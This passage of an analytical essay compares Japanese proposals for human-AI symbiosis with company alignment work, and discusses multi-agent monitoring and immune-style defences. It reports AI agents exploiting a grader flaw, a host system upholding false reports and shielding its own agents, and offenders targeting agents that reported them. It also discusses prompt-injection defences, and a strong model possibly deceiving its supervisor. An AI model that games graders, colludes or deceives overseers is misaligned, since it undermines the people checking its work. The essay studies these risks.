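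Blocking harmful actions before they took effect prevented all crime in those runs. Punishing agents afterwards worked much less well. When victims could report from anywhere, a signed record of every action proved 92% of reports, compared with 42% with witnesses alone. Crime was lower with the record in four of five matched pairs of runs. But one agent committed at least 86% of the crimes in this study and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. Offenders also targeted the agents who had reported them.

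In the last study, the agents belonged to three organisations, one of which hosted the system that checked everyone's actions. When the host cheated, it let through 71 crimes by its own agents and upheld none of the 42 complaints against them. It also upheld all 55 of its false reports against innocent agents. The other agents could have proposed removing the host's agents, but none did. When every organisation checked a shared record for itself, the same cheating led to no crimes and no false convictions in ten runs.

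Hyland-Wood and his co-authors helped design the record system they tested, so they have an interest in the result, but they registered their plans in advance and published the data. They used only one model, a prompt pushed the main offender towards crime, and the agents could not attack the record. The results still support the part of AIS that keeps verifiable records of what each agent did. They give much less support to the idea that AIs will police each other, or resist a corrupt authority, without specific instructions. Blocking crimes in advance also requires someone to list the forbidden actions, whereas AIS is supposed to catch threats that nobody has thought of.

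Another option is to have separate agents do the monitoring. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) proposes dedicated monitors that can follow the whole conversation between agents, block messages and refer cases to people. An ordinary agent sees only its own part of the conversation, so it could easily miss collusion among others. Dedicated monitors are also easier to audit because there are fewer of them, but a compromised one could do more damage.

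### When the immune system attacks the body

Biological immune systems sometimes attack healthy tissue, and AIS could do the same to harmless agents. BEAD looks for departures from normal behaviour, but these aren't always dangerous. After an earthquake, for example, the agents that run hospitals, ambulances and power grids would all behave unusually, and isolating them would cause further emergencies. A mistaken policy from the global layer could be worse, because it would reach local guardians everywhere at about the same time.

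The analogy also obscures whose interests the system serves. A person's immune system protects that person, while AIS is supposed to protect a society of humans and AIs. If the AIs decide what counts as deviant, they may come to treat human interference as part of the threat.

Shen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Native Immune System*, take the danger of autoimmunity more seriously. They propose six layers of defence, most of them built into each agent, and define an "autoimmunity rate":

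autoimmunity rate = harmless actions blocked ÷ all harmless actions tested

An agent may use a new defence only if its false-alarm rate is below a limit, typically 1–5%. Such a limit might be acceptable for an assistant whose user can overrule it, but it is at least 10,000 times the false-alarm rate in the example with a million agents. Shen and colleagues also note that it is unclear who would be responsible when a defence stops a harmless action. They haven't yet tested the design in large-scale experiments.

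Other immune-style defences protect individual models and agents. The system in *From static to adaptive* (2025) compares a language model's internal response to a request with stored examples of attacks and harmless requests. *AgentAntibody* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) addresses prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The system stores "antibodies", which are general descriptions of attacks paired with suitable responses. It creates or strengthens an antibody when a user reports a missed attack, and when a user reports a false alarm, it narrows the antibody that caused it.

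Weng and colleagues tested this on three benchmarks with four language models. Starting with no antibodies, the system scored 81.1% on a combined measure of security and usefulness, while the best existing defence scored 36.6%. The cumulative share of successful attacks fell from 35.0% after five attacks to 6.1% after 80, and the system stored fewer than three antibodies on average. This is good evidence that a defence can learn from experience without memorising every attack.

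AgentAntibody is only indirect evidence for AIS, because protecting an agent from outsiders is easier to define than protecting a society from its own members. AgentAntibody learns from its user what to allow, and the user can tell it when it was wrong. People could correct AIS in the same way in its early stages, but under the roadmap they would have little part in its decisions after 2032.

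## How these views compare with alignment work centred on deep learning

Proposals such as the AI Immune System mostly concern AIs that don't exist yet, while safety researchers at the big AI companies work mostly on models they have already trained. The table compares what Yamakawa, Takahashi and their colleagues have proposed since 2018 with ordinary safety practice at companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

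| | Japanese proposals | Practice at AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| System studied | Future superintelligences and societies of AIs | Working neural networks, mostly language models |
| Source of values | Interaction among AIs and people, starting from human values | People's ratings and written principles |
| Who holds control | People at first, then increasingly AIs | The developer, who can retrain or withdraw a model |
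| One AI or many | Many | Mostly one at a time |
| Kind of evidence | Arguments, analogies with biology, some mathematics, a few simulations | Experiments on trained models |
| What counts as success | People survive and live well, even without control | The model does what its developer intends, and tests confirm it |

The two sides could disagree about whether the same future was a success. If nobody controlled the AIs but the AIs treated people well, Yamakawa would have what he hoped for, whereas a company's safety team would have failed at its job and the good outcome would have been luck.

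### What the companies do

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about improving human feedback, 19 about interpretability, 10 about robustness to unusual inputs and 9 about tests for dangerous capabilities. None was specifically about making groups of AIs safe. The count leaves out unpublished work, and the companies' priorities have probably shifted since then with the spread of AI agents.

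The best-known feedback method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In its standard form, raters compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to give each answer a score r that predicts their choices:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If answer A scores 2 points more than answer B, a rater is predicted to prefer A 88% of the time. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, so its values come from the raters and whoever instructs them. Constitutional AI replaces many of the ratings with principles, which people also write.

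Developers also have to check whether the training worked. Interpretability researchers look inside the network, and evaluators test it for particular abilities, such as hacking. Developers can also read the reasoning that a model writes down before it answers. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argue for this in *The case for reasoning transparency*, a 2026 essay for the DeepMind Institute, Google DeepMind's outlet for essays on AGI. They say written reasoning lets people watch for scheming and deception, and they want developers to preserve that ability. This may be difficult if future models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

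The main advantage of alignment work on deep learning is that outsiders can check much of it. They have repeated interpretability experiments on dozens of open models, and some results held up less well than the original researchers had hoped. Nobody can check a claim about how superintelligences will treat each other this way. But a method that works on today's models may fail on a far more capable one, which is the case Yamakawa worries about.

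### What the Japanese critique leaves out

Emergent machine ethics (EME) is the proposal that criticises this practice most directly. In *Emergent Machine Ethics*, Yamakawa, Rzepka and colleagues (2025) contrast a "Control Paradigm" with a "Symbiosis Paradigm" and call continued human control of superintelligence infeasible. They give RLHF and formal methods as typical examples of control, and write that traditional methods aim for permanent external control and minimise an AI's autonomy.

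The EME framework gives a thin description of the approach it opposes. It cites ten works, only two of which come from alignment research at AI companies: a 2017 paper on learning from human preferences and the 2022 paper on Constitutional AI. It cites nothing on interpretability or on testing for dangerous capabilities. The claim that companies minimise autonomy is also odd, because they sell agents that work for hours without instructions.

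The biggest omission is scalable oversight, the study of how people could supervise AIs that are better than they are at the task in question. Yamakawa and his colleagues argue that human supervision will fail for exactly this reason, but AI companies have been working on the problem for years. Delaney and colleagues describe several approaches:

- In debate, two AIs criticise each other's arguments and a person decides who is right.
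- AI feedback uses one model to judge another, and the judge can be much weaker than the model it judges.
- Iterated distillation and amplification starts with a person helped by many copies of a trusted AI. Developers train a new AI to imitate the whole team, give the person copies of the new AI, and repeat.

None of these has solved the problem. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese paper on coexistence with superintelligence, discusses an experiment in which a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 and recovered much of GPT-4's ability. The paper cautions that this result may not carry over to superintelligence, because a strong model could deceive its weak supervisor and a superintelligence might have no reason to remain a learner. These are serious objections that Yamakawa could have used. He may well be right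 that control will fail, but the EME framework doesn't address the research of those who have tried hardest to make control work.

### Where the critique is right

The Japanese authors' claim that making each AI safe isn't enough is better supported. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report with 44 authors, including some at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They point out that most safety research concerns a single system, although AI agents already trade assets worth millions of dollars and recommend actions to military commanders.

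AIs that obey their owners perfectly can still cause bad outcomes. Suppose two farms draw water from the same underground source, and each has an AI that runs its pumps and does exactly what its owner wants. Pumping extra water earns a farm 3 but lowers the water table, which costs each farm 2.

| | Farm B pumps normally | Farm B pumps extra |
|---|---|---|
| Farm A pumps normally | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −2, B: 1 |
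| Farm A pumps extra | A: 1, B: −2 | A: −1, B: −1 |

Each AI earns its owner 1 more by pumping extra water, whatever the other farm does. So both pump extra, and both farms end up worse off than if neither had. More RLHF wouldn't help, because neither AI has misunderstood its owner. The farms need a water quota and some way to enforce it.

Hammond and colleagues sort such failures into three kinds. Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but fail to cooperate, conflict happens when their goals differ, and collusion happens when they cooperate although people want them to compete. Japanese authors had worked on some of this earlier. Takahashi wrote in 2018 that a network of interdependent AIs could behave unpredictably as a whole. In 2019 Yamakawa described a planet where honest agents with one common goal get in each other's way, which is an example of miscoordination. The AI Immune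 System's 2026 competition was about detecting collusion.

Hammond and colleagues are more specific about next steps, though. They call for tests of how models behave with other models, methods for detecting collusion, and secure rules for interaction between agents. They also list correlated failures among similar AIs as a risk, and this risk is the weak point of the Immune System's plan to rely on many monitors.

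AI companies have started to run experiments of this kind. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, reports that Google DeepMind gave 71 mathematical conjectures to 100 Gemini agents and told them not to cheat. One agent found a flaw in the software that graded the answers, and the trick spread within 27 minutes. 14% of the agents cheated, while about a quarter reported the cheating. This is better evidence for AIs policing each other than most of what the Japanese proposals rely on. But people had written the rule against cheating, so the agents were enforcing a human norm rather than one they had formed.

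### Symbiosis and AI societies outside Japan

Some of the most prominent advocates of AI societies work at Google. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that the idea of a single AI improving itself until it surpasses everyone is "almost certainly wrong". They expect intelligence to grow as it did with language, writing and law, through larger and better organised groups. They report that even a single reasoning model works partly by simulating a conversation among different points of view. When they amplified this conversation, the model got better at hard problems.

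They also criticise RLHF, comparing it to a parent correcting a child and saying that it can't scale to billions of agents. This is only half right, because a developer doesn't have to correct each agent separately. Hammond and colleagues note that companies can spread the cost of training a model over millions of copies. However, RLHF doesn't cover how the copies will affect one another.

Evans and colleagues instead propose "institutional alignment". A court works because the judge, lawyers and jury have defined roles, whoever fills them, and AI agents would need similar roles and rules. Governments would use their own AIs to check those of companies and of other branches of government. A labour department's AI, for example, might examine a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination. This resembles the AI Immune System, but the government AIs would enforce values that a government had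 chosen, such as due process. People would also keep working in the institutions, whereas the Immune System's roadmap leaves people little to do after 2032.

The Google paper considers whether one AI could dominate less carefully than Takahashi does, and its evidence is mostly historical. Human intelligence became social partly because a person can't copy herself or buy a bigger brain, but an AI company can do the equivalent of both. A million copies working for one owner would be a society in some sense, but one with little balance of power. Takahashi tried to identify the physical and technical limits that would stop a single AI from dominating, and he accepted that a lucky lead could become permanent.

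*Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026), a further essay on the subject published by the DeepMind Institute in September 2026, suggests that AGI may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. People would then have to learn to organise, govern and live inside such a network. In *Agent networks*, Neely (2026), an adviser on AI governance, quotes the essay as locating collective intelligence in the "rules, procedures, precedents, and feedback mechanisms" that connect the agents, but objects that even if anyone can fill a role, a named person still has to answer for the whole system. The same objection applies to the Japanese proposals, which rarely specify who would be responsible if a society of AIs did harm.

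Others are moving toward similar views. In the essay *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (2026), Bariach and Harry Law argue that building well-behaved AIs one model at a time isn't enough. A working group at the Santa Fe Institute, an American centre for research on complex systems, considered symbiogenesis, in which several organisms combine into a new form of life. According to the institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?*, the group wanted an alternative to the familiar stories in which AI either dominates people or serves them.

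Yamakawa and his EME colleagues openly draw part of the theory behind "Japanese" symbiosis from two non-Japanese ideas. "Organic alignment", from the start-up Softmax, is modelled on the way cells in a body cooperate as peers. Bratton's *After Alignment* criticises putting humans at the centre and imagines intelligence on the scale of a planet. The EME framework turns Softmax's peer cooperation into a system in which AIs and people evaluate each other, and Bratton's idea into models of how multiple intelligences interact.

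The Chinese proposal keeps more human control. Zeng and colleagues want people and superintelligence to shape their values together, but they combine this with outside supervision, fixed red lines and human authority over the final decision. They also want to build morality into the AI, which would first develop a sense of itself, then learn to work out what others think and feel, and finally come to care about them. They base this on the way parental care in mammals may have grown into wider moral concern. They admit that an AI that understands people's minds well could use that ability to deceive them, which is one reason they want to keep the supervision.

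These cases do not fit easily into a contrast between East and West. Researchers in all three countries expect many AIs and some form of coexistence. Yamakawa stands out for how much control he is willing to give up.

### Did brain research lead to coexistence?

Building a brain-like AGI might well make someone more open to coexistence with AI. The system consists of modules that have to cooperate, and its designers hope it will resemble a person. Someone who thinks of AI this way could easily go on to imagine a society of AIs that cooperate with each other and are good companions for humans.

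*Understanding Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the Future of Life Institute's edited version of Yamakawa's 2017 interview, combines all of these ideas. Yamakawa says that a brain-like AGI will be easier to talk to, and he hopes for "an ecosystem of shared intelligent agents" that includes augmented humans and public AIs. Taniguchi's work also connects these ideas mathematically, since the modules of his robots and the separate agents in collective predictive coding reach agreement in much the same way.

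The later texts give this explanation less support, because the brain disappears from them as human control does.

| Text | What the brain contributes | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Yamakawa's interview, 2017 | The design for AGI | Set the ecosystem's basic direction |
| Takahashi's scenarios, 2018 | A few comparisons | Probably not switch the ecosystem off |
| EME framework, 2025 | Nothing | Give AIs their first values, then let them develop |

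Grants for brain research and brain-based AI paid for part of Takahashi's work on the scenarios, but his argument comes from physics, economics and distributed computing. He uses the brain mainly for comparison, for instance to estimate how much energy a computation needs, and most of the argument requires no knowledge of neuroscience. The EME framework doesn't mention brain architecture. Brain architecture matters least in the proposals that go furthest towards coexistence, which suggests that it isn't the source of the emphasis on coexistence.

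Other researchers who started from the brain have reached different conclusions about safety. Byrnes and the NeuroAI researchers concentrate on reward functions and safer design. In Japan, Ichisugi, who helped to found the WBA effort, wanted the law to treat highly intelligent robots as potential weapons. Zeng and colleagues are the best case for a connection between brain-inspired AI and an interest in empathy, since several of them work in a laboratory for brain-inspired AI and they derive empathy from the biology of mammals. But one group in China doesn't show that either interest led to the other.

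The brain-based approach probably explains how these researchers met and why they started thinking about AGI early, but it explains much less about what they concluded.

### Astro Boy and the eight million gods

The participants often attribute their views to culture. When the Future of Life Institute's interviewers asked whether people in Japan see AI differently, Yamakawa first said that people everywhere are more alike than different. He then mentioned the belief that spirits, or *kami*, live in all things, which blurs the line between living things and machines. He gave examples from popular fiction, the robot boy Astro Boy and the robot cat Doraemon, who both live among humans.

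The theme came up again at the July 2025 dialogue on the symbiosis manifesto. According to the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter, Matsubara had agreed to sign "almost reflexively", which he traced to watching or reading *Astro Boy* as a child, and his personal goal is to build Astro Boy. Participants also drew on Shinto, which traditionally has "eight million gods", meaning countless spirits. They hoped for a similar world of many AIs with different values instead of one that rules everyone. Matsubara thought that Christian cultures would find an equal relationship harder to accept because they regard humans as the rulers of the world.

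There is no reason to doubt this in Matsubara's case, at least, since he is describing his own motives. It is much less convincing as an explanation of the research, because the formal arguments for symbiosis use instrumental convergence, game theory and the limits of supervision, which are all familiar in the West, and don't rely on Shinto or anime.

The cultural explanation also seems to predict more optimism than Yamakawa's own proposals show. In a LessWrong comment on why Japan tends to be passive in discussions of existential risk, he wrote that polytheism and friendly fictional robots encourage optimism and lead people to underestimate the danger. He also blamed *sontaku*, the habit of guessing what a superior wants and not objecting. But in his proposals, he starts from the possibility that humanity will go extinct or lose control, and then looks for a way to survive. If Japanese culture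 makes people relaxed about AI, it may explain why few of them joined the field, but it doesn't explain those who did.

There are also too many exceptions. Ichisugi and Iwahashi grew up with much the same popular culture, yet wanted people to limit AIs or design their motives. Bratton and the people at Softmax reached ideas similar to Yamakawa's without growing up in Japan. Support for the manifesto grew slowly even in Japan.

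A survey could settle some of this if it asked AI researchers in several countries whether they would accept an equal relationship with AI, and compared people with similar jobs. If Japanese researchers were no more willing than the others, the cultural explanation would be weaker. The published account of the dialogue offers personal stories and impressions, which aren't enough to show whether the differences are national or just reflect the participants' own preferences. The participants noticed that Western attitudes were shifting as people got used to language models, which suggests that experience matters too.

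### Working without frontier models

A more mundane explanation is that few of these researchers have a frontier model to train, open up or withdraw, so they write about questions that don't require one. Yamakawa's LessWrong comment partly supports this. He lists two obstacles, the language barrier and Japan's weak presence in both AI technology and risk strategy, which leads other countries to expect little from it. ALIGN's budget is also about zero, which is too little to develop a training method for the largest models.

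The timing also partly supports it. In 2017 Yamakawa ran a corporate AI laboratory, expected his own community to reach AGI by about 2030, and thought people could steer the result. By 2024 other companies were far ahead with language models, and he was planning for a superintelligence that nobody could control. Someone who expects a foreign company to build AGI may be more inclined to ask how to live with it than someone who expects to build it and so has good reason to ask how to make it safe. This is an inference from the dates, and Yamakawa doesn't give it as his reason.

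This can't be the full explanation, because the basic ideas are older. Yamakawa outlined his future society in 2015 and Takahashi published the ecosystem scenario in 2018, when their side still hoped to be in the lead.

Lack of access to frontier models also doesn't force anyone to write theory. Researchers with modest budgets do interpretability work on open models and run experiments on commercial ones, as Masumori and Ikegami did with their energy-starved agents. The eight editors of the EME workshop's proceedings all work at universities, four in Japan and four in Europe (Slavkovik, Yamakawa and colleagues, 2026, in *Machine Ethics*). Machine-ethics researchers in Europe have no frontier models either, and many of them have spent twenty years on formal rules that people can verify, so researchers with limited computing evidently still have a lot of choice in what they study.

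The clearest counterexample is Google, whose researchers have access to some of the best models in the world and still write about symbiosis and societies of agents. The Japanese researchers' position therefore explains fairly well the kind of evidence their proposals use, but not why they chose their subject.

If it is right, better access should change how these researchers work. ALIGN's circle shows some signs of this. The Immune System competition was an ordinary machine-learning task, and the EME framework would use mainstream training methods to give AIs their first values. Yamakawa is also based in the University of Tokyo's Matsuo-Iwasawa Laboratory, which specialises in deep learning, so he has some contact with the mainstream.

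### The danger from humans

Another reason for Yamakawa's views, which he has given for as long as he has written about them, is that he thinks people are dangerous. This fear was behind his 2017 image of a room full of bombs and his 2019 proposal for AI peacekeepers. Yamakawa and colleagues repeat the point in the EME framework and use it to distinguish intelligence symbiosis from similar proposals abroad. They write that work on organic alignment contains almost nothing about nuclear war or bioterrorism, and that *After Alignment* treats dangers people create mainly in connection with issues like climate change. Intelligence symbiosis would have a friendly superintelligence manage catastrophic technologies.

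This accounts for the feature that the other explanations cover poorly. A company that trusts its own staff more than its model will want the staff to keep control. Yamakawa doesn't much trust either people or AIs, so giving AIs some control can seem safer to him. People can share his fear and still reject his conclusion, since a superintelligence that manages the world's weapons would be at least as dangerous as the governments that manage them now. But his argument deserves an answer on its merits, whatever his nationality or training.

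The argument also comes mostly from one person, Hiroshi Yamakawa. He wrote or helped to write the peacekeeping paper, the life revolution, Post-Singularity Symbiosis, the manifesto and the EME framework, and he chairs the group behind the Immune System. Takahashi reached the ecosystem scenario by a different route. With so few authors, any theory about "the Japanese view" may describe only Yamakawa's view. Japan's government AI Safety Institute is separate from ALIGN and far bigger.

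### Who cites whom

Ideas have travelled mostly into the Japanese work rather than out of it. Takahashi's 2018 paper cites Bostrom and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, but no alignment research from AI companies. The EME framework's reference list includes a little of that research, along with Softmax and Bratton. The essay by Evans and colleagues has 29 references, none to Yamakawa or Takahashi, although its subject is close to the ecosystem scenario. Zeng and colleagues don't cite either of them among 57 works, more than a dozen of which are from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The multi-agent risk report lists 30 author institutions, none in Japan.

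People seem to have had similar ideas independently, and the Japanese versions were often earlier but much less visible. The pattern is clear, although it rests on only a few papers and the Google essay is very short. Evans and colleagues published in *Science*, while Yamakawa and his colleagues posted the EME framework on LessWrong, where one copy of his profile shows a karma score of 25 (the site's running total of readers' votes).

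Workshops have done more than citations to connect the two sides. Three speakers from the 2025 workshop on Post-Singularity Symbiosis later signed the manifesto. Yamakawa's group joined European specialists in formal methods for the 2026 workshop in Singapore. A month earlier, the EME framework had classed formal methods as a form of control. The *Report on the First International Workshop on Emergent Machine Ethics* traces the formal-methods tradition back to a 2005 symposium and presents the two approaches as complementary. However, the organisers were mostly academics, and the AI companies whose models would have to follow these norms were hardly involved.
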